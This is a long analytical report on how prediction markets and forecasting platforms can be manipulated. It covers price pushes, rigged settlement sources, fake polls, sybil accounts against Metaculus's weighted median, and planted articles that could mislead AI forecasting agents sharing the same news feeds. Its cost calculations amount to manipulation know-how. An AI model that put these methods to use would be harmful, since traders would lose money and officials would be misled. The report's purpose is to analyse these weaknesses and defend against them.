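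The researchers repeated the test with real money when Manifold briefly introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at close to one for one. From December 2024 to February 2025 they bet on 110 of these markets, spending an average of $15.72 per market and $1,729 in total. They reduced each push from five points to four because their earlier paper was already circulating and a series of five-point jumps might have looked suspicious.

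The gap between the two groups started at about 8 points and shrank over the next six days, but the markets that had been pushed up stayed higher every day. The experiment ended when Manifold closed the dollar markets. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main study, but the dollar markets were busier. Among markets that had traded in the previous day, reversion was 43% with dollars and 51% with play money. The sample is too small to conclude that dollars slowed correction, but there is no sign that they sped it up. If the original prices were right and near 50%, the average expected loss per bet was about 60 cents.

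### Questions that settle far in the future

The sample included many questions about AI, but not the long-range ones that people often cite in debates about AI risk. The main experiment excluded markets due to settle after 2025, and the follow-up excluded those due to settle after 2026. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that longer-running markets, such as those ending in 2030, may be relatively easy to manipulate but are less typical of those on other platforms.

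The likely reason is that traders earn little by correcting the price on a question that settles years from now. If somebody has pushed a price from a correct 50% to 55%, a "no" share costs 45 cents and is worth 50, a return of 11%. That is excellent if the question settles next month, but it comes to about 0.75% a year if the question settles at the end of 2040. The trader could sell sooner if the price went back to 50%, but other people would have to help correct it, and they face the same poor return. A platform that pays interest on stakes removes part of the problem.

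Nobody could collect on a winning bet that humans will go extinct, so traders who think the market price is too low have no financial reason to raise it. Someone who wants the risk to look small can therefore expect little opposition.

The Manifold results therefore probably overstate how quickly traders would correct a long-range AI market. They don't support a precise estimate for 2040, but a push that loses 44% of its effect in 60 days on a short question could easily last many months on a long one.

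### Experiments in which prices recovered

Earlier research was more reassuring. In a 2004 review quoted by Rasooly and Rozzi, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect on prices "except during a short transition phase".

In one of the main experiments, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses at live racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The tracks used pari-mutuel betting, in which the winners share the pool, so a horse's odds depend on how much of the money is on it. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, the effect on the odds had disappeared within about 20 minutes. But cancelling the bets removed Camerer's money from the pool, which by itself pushed the odds back. Races are also frequent and similar enough for regular bettors to agree roughly on what a horse's odds should be, and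 the result is only minutes away. A market on whether a country will pass an AI law has none of these advantages.

In 2000, the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf ran an experiment closer to the Manifold study. They made 15 bets on two linked presidential election markets at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange set up for research, and did not find the lasting effects that appeared on Manifold. Fifteen bets on one election are enough to detect a large change over a few hours, but hardly enough to detect a three-point shift after two months, by which time news has moved the price many times.

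People have also tried to move political odds for their own reasons, or accused others of it. Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* recounts that Democrats called the New York betting market "rigged" in 1916, when their candidate, Woodrow Wilson, was behind. On 23 October 2012 a trader placed a large order on Intrade, then a leading prediction market, and Mitt Romney's price jumped from just under 41 cents to nearly 49. The price quickly fell back, and the press hardly noticed. This is good evidence that traders in a major presidential market would not accept an unexplained eight-point jump. It does not rule out slower buying that nobody noticed, because only conspicuous attempts get recorded.

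Laboratory markets let researchers control what each trader knows. In an experiment Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006, some traders earned more if the price was high. Prices were no less accurate than in markets without such traders, because the others expected a bias and changed the offers they would accept. But in an experiment Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter published in 2013, the manipulators had plenty of money and cared only about moving the price. Their trading stopped the market from gathering information and misled people who were using its prices to make forecasts.

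These studies show that both outcomes are possible. They are a poor guide to how often each would occur outside the lab, because the traders are usually undergraduates betting on simple puzzles, such as the number of balls in an urn, and each study can run only a few markets.

### Manipulators as a source of profit

Hanson and Oprea argue, using a model they published in 2009, that a manipulator's losses pay for other people's research. In the model, other traders know that a manipulator may be present, but not which way or how hard the manipulator wants to push the price. The more the manipulator is likely to lose, the more other traders can earn by investigating the question, so the price can end up more accurate than in a market that nobody wanted to manipulate.

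The argument fails if nobody suspects that the price is wrong or nobody can find out the truth. The reward must also be large enough to justify the research, and on Manifold it almost certainly was not. In a market near 50%, a push at the experiment's $2 limit would have offered about ten cents to whoever corrected it, too little for an evening of reading about Ukrainian politics. The lasting effects that Rasooly and Rozzi found are therefore compatible with Hanson and Oprea's model, in which such a small reward would prompt hardly any research. The $44,000 bet on Mahan offered a far larger reward, and other traders bet against Mahan to collect it.

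A manipulator who needs only a small change has an advantage, because other traders would make very little profit by correcting it. For example, pushing a price from 53% to 57% could be enough to get an event called "likely" in an intelligence report.

The simulation by Smart and colleagues supports part of Hanson and Oprea's reasoning. Its well-informed bettors earned more when a whale with a biased estimate was present, whatever share of the money the whale had. But their trading did not remove the error completely, and the reason is simple arithmetic. In a simplified version of the model, each bettor's demand is proportional to their budget and to the difference between their estimate and the price. The price settles where the demands cancel out, which makes it an average of everyone's estimates weighted by their money:

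*Error in the price = whale's share of all the money × error in the whale's estimate*

A whale with 40% of the money and an estimate ten points too high therefore moves the price by four points. In the full simulation, which had 100 other bettors, the whale began to cause meaningful errors when it held about 40% of the money, or about 67 times as much as the average other bettor.

Whether that makes manipulation hard depends on the market. In a presidential race, 40% of the money would be an enormous sum. Polymarket's market on Amazon having the best AI model had $812 of trading, so several hundred dollars might be enough, though trading volume is only a rough guide to how much money the traders have. On Polymarket's congressional markets, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that the top 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume, and ten wallets for 17%. These wallets could belong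 to excellent forecasters. One trader can use several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher.

Smart and colleagues also examined herding, in which bettors adjust their own estimates towards the market price. Small and moderate amounts of herding made little difference to how fast the price recovered from a whale with 30% of the money. When bettors paid attention only to the price, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth. The simulated bettors ignore how their own orders affect the price, an effect that matters on a real market. A real whale would notice it and might trade more cautiously to get better prices, or more aggressively if the aim was to be seen.

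### Nine seconds in Los Angeles

The most striking evidence that prices recover quickly comes from Kalshi. Before the June 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a trader bet more than a million dollars on one candidate, Spencer Pratt. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* reports that, according to Kalshi's own study of the market, the bet moved the odds for only nine seconds.

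Kalshi earns money from election betting and was answering critics who want it banned, so its choice of example deserves some suspicion. Few markets can take a million-dollar bet. Kalshi's congressional markets together had attracted $93 million by August, and 95% of that was on 50 races. The result suggests that a sudden large order will fail in a very busy market, but it has little bearing on the thousands of small ones.

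A quick recovery does not prove that the earlier price was right. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reports that in the days before the vote, both markets favoured Pratt to finish second and reach the November runoff, while the largest polls had him third. During the count, Kalshi reported that his chance of advancing had dropped from 82% to 23%, and he finished third. An 82% favourite loses about one time in six, so one defeat does not show that the market had been distorted. But if many enthusiastic supporters had been buying for weeks, the price could have been too high all along, and a test of how fast it recovered from one large order would not have revealed this.

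Kalshi's claim also conflicts with a prediction by Rasooly and Rozzi, who expected a manipulated price change of a given size to last longer in a market with a great deal of money in it. They reasoned that reversing the change would take more money than most traders have, and that such an expensive bet might convince other traders that the buyer knew something. If the nine-second figure is correct, they were wrong about at least one such market, perhaps because its traders included firms with plenty of money.

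### Why some prices recover and others do not

Nobody can research a candidate in nine seconds, so the traders who restored Pratt's price must already have had their own estimates, and many probably used automated programs to act on them. Speed alone would not have restored the price. Bots also did much of the trading on Manifold, but the pushes there lasted for weeks, presumably because few of the bots had an independent estimate of, for example, whether a particular minister would resign.

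Whether traders have an independent estimate to compare with the price explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Racetrack bettors have long experience of similar races, an election has polls, and a question on Metaculus has a public crowd forecast. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulation, too, a price was especially hard to move when all the traders started with the same belief. When traders have no other source, an unexplained rise suggests that someone else has heard news first, and some of them will follow it.

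The size of the push matters for the same reason. A rise from 50% to 55% on an obscure question is easier to believe than a rise to 96% for a candidate with 4% in the polls. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes would fade because other traders would not believe them, though they tested only one size in each experiment. They also think their results understate what a determined manipulator could do, because they bet only once in each market.

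Liquidity makes a price more expensive to move and usually brings more traders who watch it. According to Good Authority, the political scientist Andrew Hall reviewed past attempts at manipulation and likewise concluded that it is not easy in general but gets easier where little money is at stake. Liquidity that comes only from a sponsor's subsidy also makes the price more expensive to move, and makes correcting it more profitable, but it does not bring in anyone who knows the answer.

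Markets on AI risk tend to be weak on all these points. Many are thin and settle years from now, and traders have no regular polls or past races to compare them with. Informed people also disagree so widely about AI that a price of 10% or 25% for a serious accident could seem reasonable. An official who sees such a price move by five percentage points therefore can't safely assume that traders would have corrected it if it were wrong.

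How long a push needs to last depends on how the price is used. A few minutes may be enough for a screenshot or a headline. If a ministry checks the price on a fixed day each quarter, the manipulator only has to distort it on that day. Moving a monthly average by the full amount requires keeping the price distorted all month. If traders in the constant-product example undo a five-point push once a day, the manipulator has to make it 30 times, which raises the outlay from $105.50 to about $3,165 and the expected loss from $5 to about $150. If nobody corrects the price, the first $105.50 is enough for the whole month. Averaging therefore protects an active market much better than a neglected one.

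AI agents could shorten or prolong the effect of a manipulation. Few people would spend an evening correcting a price to earn ten cents, but they might run an agent that could investigate the question for five cents. If many operators ran such agents, small errors on obscure markets might disappear much faster than they did in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiments, which ended in February 2025. But a manipulator could use an agent to watch the market and trade again whenever the price moved back. Correction also requires agents to have good reasons for disagreeing with the manipulated price. If they all rely on the same model or the same few web pages, they may all miss the same error. If they treat the price as evidence, they will act as the most trusting traders did in the simulations.

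## Rigging what settles a bet or what bettors read

A manipulator who pushes up a market price has to keep buying while other traders profit from pushing it back down. Falsifying the record that settles the bet avoids this problem. The false record only has to last until the bet is settled, and each winning share then pays a full dollar, however little the bettor paid for it.

In a hypothetical example, a bettor spends $1,000 on 10,000 shares in an unlikely outcome, at 10 cents each. Each share pays $1 if the outcome occurs. If tampering with the record gives that outcome a one-in-three chance, the shares are worth about $3,330 on average. The bettor can spend up to about $2,330 on tampering before expecting to lose money.

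Some of the sources used to settle bets are easy to tamper with. French authorities investigated whether someone had tampered with a weather device at a Paris airport to win a Polymarket bet on the temperature, according to Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026). Kalshi and Polymarket also allowed bets on "mindshare", an AI-generated score of online popularity. Garbage Day's *Spotify And Kalshi Are Fighting Over Whether Malcolm Todd Has Fans* reports that the score was so easy to manipulate that its makers changed their ranking system twice before the betting began.

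The price in one market can settle a bet in another. In September 2024, a side bet on Polymarket depended on the odds in the site's main presidential election market, so bettors could win it without predicting the election. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* recounts traders' allegations that wealthy bettors were placing large orders in the main market to win about $4 million in the side bet. The traders' evidence was screenshots of large sell orders and sharp price swings, which don't establish who traded or why.

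### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Dai and colleagues' study of last-second Bitcoin trading offers much better evidence. Polymarket launched the five-minute bet on 12 February 2026 and settled it using prices from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. The researchers compared trading on Binance, the largest of those exchanges, before and after the launch.

Bitcoin's price usually changed very little in five minutes (the median was 0.066%), so a small push in the last few seconds could change who won the bet, even though the Bitcoin market is large. In a typical five-minute period, people traded $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance and about 105,000 one-dollar shares on Polymarket.

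After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The rise was nearly four times as large when Polymarket's odds were still close to even, when a push was most likely to matter. The quick price reversals also appeared only after the launch.

The researchers then labelled a period "manipulated" if trading in its final ten seconds was among the most lopsided tenth, relative to the rest of that period. These 1,613 periods fell disproportionately at night and on weekends, when less money is needed to move Bitcoin. When late trading in these periods went against a side with at least a 90% chance on Polymarket, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in other periods.

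This comparison shows that late trading can decide a bet, but any large order moves the price, even an innocent one. The label would also apply to a tenth of all periods even if nobody were cheating. After Polymarket changed its rules and removed most of the incentive to push prices, 6.2% of periods still met the same standard, down from 10.3% just before. Many of the periods labelled as manipulated therefore probably reflect ordinary trading. The stronger evidence of manipulation is when the pushes began, where they were concentrated and how they faded after the rule change.

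Dai and colleagues also considered whether the late orders came from market makers, the professional traders who offer to buy and sell throughout the period. A market maker who has sold many "up" shares can buy Bitcoin to limit the possible loss. But this doesn't fit a sudden burst of orders that overturns a near-certain result, because market makers would normally trade gradually and have little left to protect against once one side is almost certain to win.

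Ordinary bettors bore most of the losses:

| Group | Wallets | Result in "manipulated" periods | Result in other periods |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

These figures exclude fees. The gain in the top row partly results from how the researchers chose the wallets, since each had to have traded in at least five "manipulated" periods and made at least $2,000 from them. The same wallets roughly broke even in other periods, so their owners were probably not just better at predicting Bitcoin, though some may have been lucky. The bursts suggest automated trading, which a simple script could do.

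### Longer periods and average prices

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin bet used the same kind of settlement price but showed little sign of manipulation. Its launch increased the imbalance in the final ten seconds by only about 7%, and the researchers found no sign of the price reversing afterwards. They explain that a longer period gives Bitcoin more time to move well away from its starting price, so a push of a given size is less likely to change the winner. In their mathematical model, that likelihood falls towards zero as the period grows.

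The extra time may be only part of the explanation. If Bitcoin's price moves like a random walk, tripling the period makes a very close finish only about 42% less common. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute bet existed, when fewer bettors may have thought of pushing the price. An institution choosing a settlement rule should not assume that a fifteen-minute period is safe in itself.

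The evidence for averaging is stronger. Polymarket adopted a 60-second average in August 2026, under which a push in the last ten seconds moves the closing figure a sixth as much. In the 79 days before Polymarket began averaging, a side with at least a 90% chance lost 27% of the time when there was late trading against it. In the first 79 days of the 60-second average, such a side lost 2.5% of the time after late trading against it, close to the 2% in periods without such trading.

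Dai and colleagues also followed 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in "manipulated" periods before the change, and found that these wallets made only $8,000 in such periods afterwards. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because a group chosen for its past winnings tends to do worse later, and only 323 of the wallets were still trading. But the researchers found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their pushes over the full minute.

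They also suggest closing the bet at a random moment or limiting how much each bettor can stake. A stake limit would do little against a sybil attack, in which one bettor divides a large stake among many wallets.

### Half a million artificial streams

In June 2026, Kalshi offered a bet on which artists would have a number-one song on Spotify's daily American chart for at least one day that month. Traders had given Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings" about a 2.5% chance. Then its American streams rose by nearly 70% between Sunday 28 June and Monday 29 June, and it reached number one. People who had bet on it in the preceding week made about 20 times their stake, according to Financial Times figures reported in PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*.

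Caleb Davies, a trader who follows music charts closely, publicly called the jump suspicious on Tuesday. On Wednesday Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams, and the song fell to fourth place. Kalshi had already paid the winners. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026) estimates that about $3 million was traded in the market.

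Davies calculated that such a jump had a one-in-77-octillion chance of happening at random, but the calculation assumes that daily changes follow a bell curve, which is unrealistic for songs that can suddenly become popular online. Spotify's finding that the streams were artificial is far better evidence. Spotify uses "artificial" for plays generated by bots or scripts, and nothing published suggests that a more capable AI agent was involved.

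It is less clear that a bettor was responsible. Gil (2026), in *Spotify Removes Fraudulent Streams Amid Suspicious Kalshi Bets*, notes that Spotify did not confirm a connection with betting and that there is no definitive evidence against Kalshi's traders. When Davies complained, Kalshi's head of enforcement suggested that its traders might simply have copied bets on Polymarket, but Davies replied that Polymarket's version had not included Todd. That weakens Kalshi's explanation but doesn't identify who bought the streams. Someone could have bought them just to promote the song. There is no suggestion that Todd or his team was involved.

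This was a real attack on a chart, whatever its motive, but a different rule for settling the bet would have made it useless for betting. A bet on total streams for the month would have required many more false plays, because the song would have had to beat the leader's total for the whole month. Kalshi could also have waited a few days before paying and accepted any corrections Spotify made in the meantime. Spotify has since planned extra checks before it publishes its charts, but these would help only if they catch the false plays in time.

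### Bets on the best AI model

Polymarket and Kalshi also take monthly bets on the top of Arena's text leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) explains how the December bets will be settled. Kalshi will check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time on the 31st and pay people who bet on the leading model. Polymarket will check two hours later and pay those who bet on the company with the leading model. Polymarket's market attracted $36.3 million of trading in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026, compared with about $97,000 for Kalshi's that October.

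The top scores can be very close. On 24 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,539 points, ahead of two other Google models, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. On Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means voters are expected to prefer Carbon to Argon only about 51.6% of the time. False votes that put Argon first would change the winner on Kalshi, but Google would still win on Polymarket. A manipulator targeting Polymarket's larger pool would have to lift another company's model above all three.

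Even a small chance of success could make that worthwhile. On the same day, Polymarket's price for Anthropic in the November market was 1.45 cents. At that price, $1,000 would buy about 69,000 shares, if enough were on offer. If false votes could raise Anthropic's chance to 5%, those shares would be worth about $3,450 on average. The manipulator could spend up to $2,450 on the votes before expecting a loss. The number of votes needed would depend on how far behind Anthropic's best model was.

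Betting on Arena's ranking gives people with no interest in AI a reason to distort a ranking that customers and officials use. Bettors then forecast the distorted ranking, so the market price can seem to confirm it. An official who saw the same company leading on Arena, Kalshi and Polymarket might think three sources agreed, when all three depended on the same votes.

A manipulated Bitcoin price starts to recover within seconds, but a false vote affects Arena's scores until Arena removes it, which could be after the bet has settled. Averaging the ranking over a week would therefore help less than averaging did with Bitcoin, because a manipulator could cast the votes a week earlier. The markets would do better to delay payment while Arena looks for suspicious votes, and then settle on the corrected ranking.

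### An unverified claim of success

In early 2025, a Reddit user claimed to have profited by casting false votes on the live leaderboard and betting on the result. Other users discussing the post put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000. The poster appears to have used a script, but the claim remains unverified.

Arena denied that the attack could have worked. It said that a simple Python script could not overcome its defences, and that it might have discarded the votes without the user noticing. It also promised a test to show that such attacks fail. The forum removed the post, reportedly at Arena's request.

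Several readers found the denial unconvincing. The user had described the method in detail, so Arena should have been able to look for those votes, but its reply did not say it had found and blocked them. The user's story has an equally serious gap, because even if the bet made a profit, the favoured model might have finished first without any false votes. Arena's voting records could settle the matter if they showed when the votes arrived, whether Arena counted them and how the ranking would have looked without them.

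### Fake polls and real bettors

False information can also distort a price without changing the source that settles the bet. Someone could buy shares in a candidate at 20 cents, publish a fake poll, and sell at 25 cents to people who believed it. This could be profitable even if the candidate lost, but the trader would have to sell before anyone exposed the poll.

In August 2026, a fictitious polling company called Median Strategies published invented results for the Los Angeles mayoral race and for elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Several news organisations reported the figures as real. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, shared the mayoral poll, which showed her ahead. The Los Angeles Times then revealed that the poll was fake, and The Guardian identified a 21-year-old man as the person behind the company. There is no evidence that an AI agent carried out the hoax.

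The man called it "a short-term social experiment" and said he had placed no bets on those races. Michigan Public, citing two people with direct knowledge of his trades, reports that Kalshi found an account in his name but no bets on the races. A Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there. That is weaker evidence, because people can trade anonymously on Polymarket's overseas platform. An associate could also have placed bets, though nobody has produced evidence of this.

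Kalshi presented the episode as proof that election markets filter out misinformation. Its spokesman said the markets "barely reacted at all" while news outlets and campaigns treated the poll as real. This is plausible, since traders who bet on a false poll lose money and a company with no record should make them suspicious. But Kalshi has a commercial interest in the claim, and its spokesman gave no price data to support it.

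A steady price would not by itself show that traders had recognised the fake. They might not have seen the poll, or its figures might have matched what they already believed. Eddie Vale, a Democratic strategist, argues that these markets mostly follow polls and news with a delay. He had worked for David Crowley, who won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor after being a long shot both in the polls and on Kalshi. That one upset is weak evidence, but if Vale is right, a fake poll under a respected pollster's name could do much more damage.

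Kalshi could test its claim by comparing how prices moved after the fake polls with how they moved after equally surprising genuine polls. If prices moved after the genuine polls but not after the fake ones, that would be good evidence that traders could tell them apart.

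## Fake accounts and copied forecasters on forecasting platforms

A fake poll moves a prediction market's price only if traders believe it. On a platform that weights forecasts by the number of forecasters rather than the money they bet, a manipulator can shift the combined forecast without persuading anyone, by opening more accounts.

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this kind of attack its name. It considered networks that store copies of a file on several computers in case one fails. If one computer can pose as five, a single owner may hold all five copies. The network could ask each member to solve a hard puzzle to prove it is a separate computer, but someone with ten times the computing power of an ordinary member can solve ten puzzles and pass as ten members. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible, except under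 the unrealistic assumptions that members have similar resources and that the network can coordinate its tests. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, which covered 90 papers, found no general solution.

A forecasting platform is better placed than those networks to keep out fake accounts, because its owner is a central authority that could check users' identities. Metaculus's open sign-up brings in more forecasters but also lets in fake accounts. Anonymous online surveys have the same weakness. Credentials that prove each account belongs to a different person could help. Without them, the damage a fake account can do depends on how the platform combines forecasts.

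### Means, medians and recent forecasts

Suppose 100 honest forecasters put the chance of an event at 10% on average, and a manipulator adds forecasts of 90% from 20 accounts. The mean rises to (100 × 10 + 20 × 90) ÷ 120, or about 23%.

The median is harder to move. With 120 forecasts, it lies between the 60th and 61st lowest, and both of those are honest because the fakes are all at the top. The fakes move the median from the middle of the honest forecasts to their 60th percentile.

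The size of that shift in percentage points depends on how much the honest forecasters disagree. If nearly all of them say between 8% and 12%, the median will hardly change. But if 55 of them say 5% and 45 say 60%, as might happen on a question about AI risk, eleven fake forecasts of 60% would lift the median from 5% to 60% without any of them looking like an outlier.

Statisticians compare methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of contributions that lets a manipulator push the result as far as they like. It is 50% for a median and practically zero for a mean. For example, if a question has no upper limit, 99 people expect an event in 2035 and one enters the year 12035, the mean is 2135. On probability questions, limiting answers to between 0% and 100% restricts how far each fake answer can move the mean.

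A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. If all 100 honest forecasters say 10%, discarding the top and bottom tenth of forecasts removes 12 of the 20 fakes and gives 16.7%. Discarding the top and bottom fifth removes all the fakes, but also 24 honest forecasts from the bottom and only four from the top, which still raises the result when honest forecasters disagree.

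Metaculus gives extra weight to recent forecasts, which helps its median respond to news but makes it much easier to attack. The site orders forecasters' latest forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. If the 20 fakes are the newest of the 120 forecasts, they hold about 65% of the weight, and the median becomes whatever value they submit. Only 13 new accounts would be needed to outweigh 100 older honest forecasts, and 43 to outweigh 1,000.

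Fake accounts lose influence as honest forecasters update their forecasts. However, Metaculus lets users "reaffirm" a forecast, which enters the same number again with a new date, so fake accounts could use this to regain influence. Excluding bots by default doesn't help if they pose as people. An institution that relies on the platform's aggregate forecast should also look at the unweighted median and at how many recent forecasts came from new accounts.

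### Earning a good record first

Giving more weight to forecasters with a good record would make new accounts less useful to a manipulator. If each fake account had a tenth of the weight of an honest forecaster, the 20 fakes would raise the mean from 10% to only 11.6%.

Metaculus used to publish a figure of this kind, called the Metaculus Prediction, but deprecated it in November 2024. On questions that settled in 2021, its Brier score (a measure of error where lower is better) was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary median. The extra complexity added almost no accuracy. Most of those forecasters were presumably sincere, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the figure would resist an attack.

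A patient manipulator could still cheaply build up a record on questions they don't care about and use it on the one they do. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the makers of the top 15 prize-winning bots in a fall 2025 survey spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, forecasts on 100 questions would cost $140. The manipulator could enter them from all 20 accounts with small changes, though the similarity might expose the accounts.

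Luck can also produce a good record. A manipulator with 1,024 accounts could enter every possible combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and one account would get all ten right. A platform should therefore ask for a long record before giving an account much weight. Even then, a false forecast on a question that settles in 2040 would not damage the account's score for years.

### How well AI agents forecast

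There is now little doubt that agents can earn such records honestly. The best evidence comes from live Metaculus tournaments, in which declared bots and paid professionals forecast the same future events. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts, so they cannot copy them.

*FutureEval Spring Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten leading bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professionals in spring 2026. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened, so a gap of 1.25 points means that the bots' probabilities for the true outcome were typically about 1% lower in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, or about 18%.

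Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. Human professionals still took the top four individual places when Metaculus ranked everyone together.

Agents also do well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete openly with the public. One made by the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August agents held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the leaderboard is public.

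The evidence from ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats. The problem doesn't apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where humans and AI systems forecast in the same season.

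A manipulator would not need a large laboratory. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in the spring tournament.

### When a hundred forecasters count as two

The combined forecast of a crowd of agents can also be misleading even when every operator is honest. If many of the agents run on the same few models, they may make the same mistakes, which don't cancel out when their forecasts are combined.

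The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as the crowd's. For n equally accurate forecasters, it is

*Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

where r is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. At zero, one forecaster's error tells you nothing about another's. At one, everybody makes the same error. The formula follows from the variance of an average, which is (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n times the variance of a single forecast.

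| Correlation of errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the correlation between agents is r, their effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, however many join. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 agents are equivalent to about two independent forecasters, and 1,000 are equivalent to hardly any more.

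Adding such agents to a human crowd can make it worse. Say 20 independent people are joined by 100 agents whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and everyone is equally accurate individually. If the platform averages all 120 forecasts equally, the effective number falls from 20 to 2.8, because the agents' shared errors swamp the people's forecasts. If it counted the agents together as roughly two people, the effective number would rise to 22. (Real people's errors are correlated too, so the harm would be smaller in practice.)

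Excluding declared bots does not remove the problem, since people consult AI models before entering their own forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, improved accuracy by 24–28%. An assistant can improve each person's forecasts and still make the crowd's average less accurate, because it can make people's errors more correlated. In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, if an assistant cut everyone's squared error by a quarter but raised the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0.3, the squared error of the crowd's average would roughly double.

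### How alike the agents are

AI forecasters seem to have a lot in common. The ten best-placed bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey (excluding Metaculus's own bots) all used a recent model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and nine used GPT-5.4. Some builders deliberately guard against shared errors. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in that tournament, included xAI's Grok because its errors were less correlated with those of the other models.

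Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) put the same questions to two commercial AI forecasters. They gave 7% and 8.8% chances that colds would become half as common by 2040, and 1% and 2.2% chances that the United States and China would sign a certain kind of treaty to slow down AI. This agreement doesn't prove that they share an error, because a human superforecaster gave 5–10% on the first question, and all three may have been right.

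The tournament results also hint that bots make similar errors. In spring, the best bot alone scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around two points below. Teams of ten did not clearly outperform teams of two, as one would expect if the bots' errors were similar, but each added bot was also slightly weaker and the scores were noisy. Larger teams did worse, and in summer all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below the professionals. Metaculus links the spring decline to the weaker bots in large teams, so it isn't good evidence of correlated errors.

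A platform could estimate the correlation from its own records, but comparing forecasts with outcomes would exaggerate it. If two agents independently give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both miss by 70 points, even if 70% was the right forecast. The platform could better test for correlation by checking whether the agents depart from a strong independent forecast, such as the professionals', in the same direction on the same questions.

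### Misleading many agents at once

Agents that read the same sources can make the same errors even if they use different models. Most of Metaculus's own bots get their news from one service, AskNews. The bots need some research of this kind. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live test in which removing search made an AI forecaster's Brier score 3.6 times as bad.

A false article could therefore move the median forecast more than fake accounts could. If it persuaded 100 honest agents to raise their forecasts from 10% to 40%, the median would rise by 30 points. An article claiming that the event had already happened would be especially dangerous, because bot makers report that their bots sometimes mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain forecast.

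It is unknown how often planted text would succeed. The Metaculus tournaments measured the bots' accuracy with ordinary news, and nobody tried to deceive them with planted articles. An agent that reads hundreds of pages might notice that only one reports the event. In the fall 2025 survey, winners used an average of 1.75 research services and other respondents used one. However, a second service doesn't help if it finds the same false article.

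Market prices are another shared source. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market or the current figure from a forecasting platform. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it after correction for the number of tests. Good Judgment adds that when an AI system anchors on a price, its forecast moves with the market. A small bet on a thinly traded Manifold market could then shift dozens of AI forecasts, which an official might mistake for independent confirmation.

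### Agents trading with each other

If agents can use each other's trades to work out what the others know, they may be able to pool scattered information instead of repeating the same error. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in simulated prediction markets. Three agents received different pieces of information that together revealed the answer to a yes-or-no question, and took turns trading against a market maker that used Hanson's logarithmic rule.

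In the easiest version, each agent received one clue, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of the three clues were positive. An agent with a positive clue should move the price to 75%. The next agent can infer that clue from the price and, if its own is also positive, move the price to 100%.

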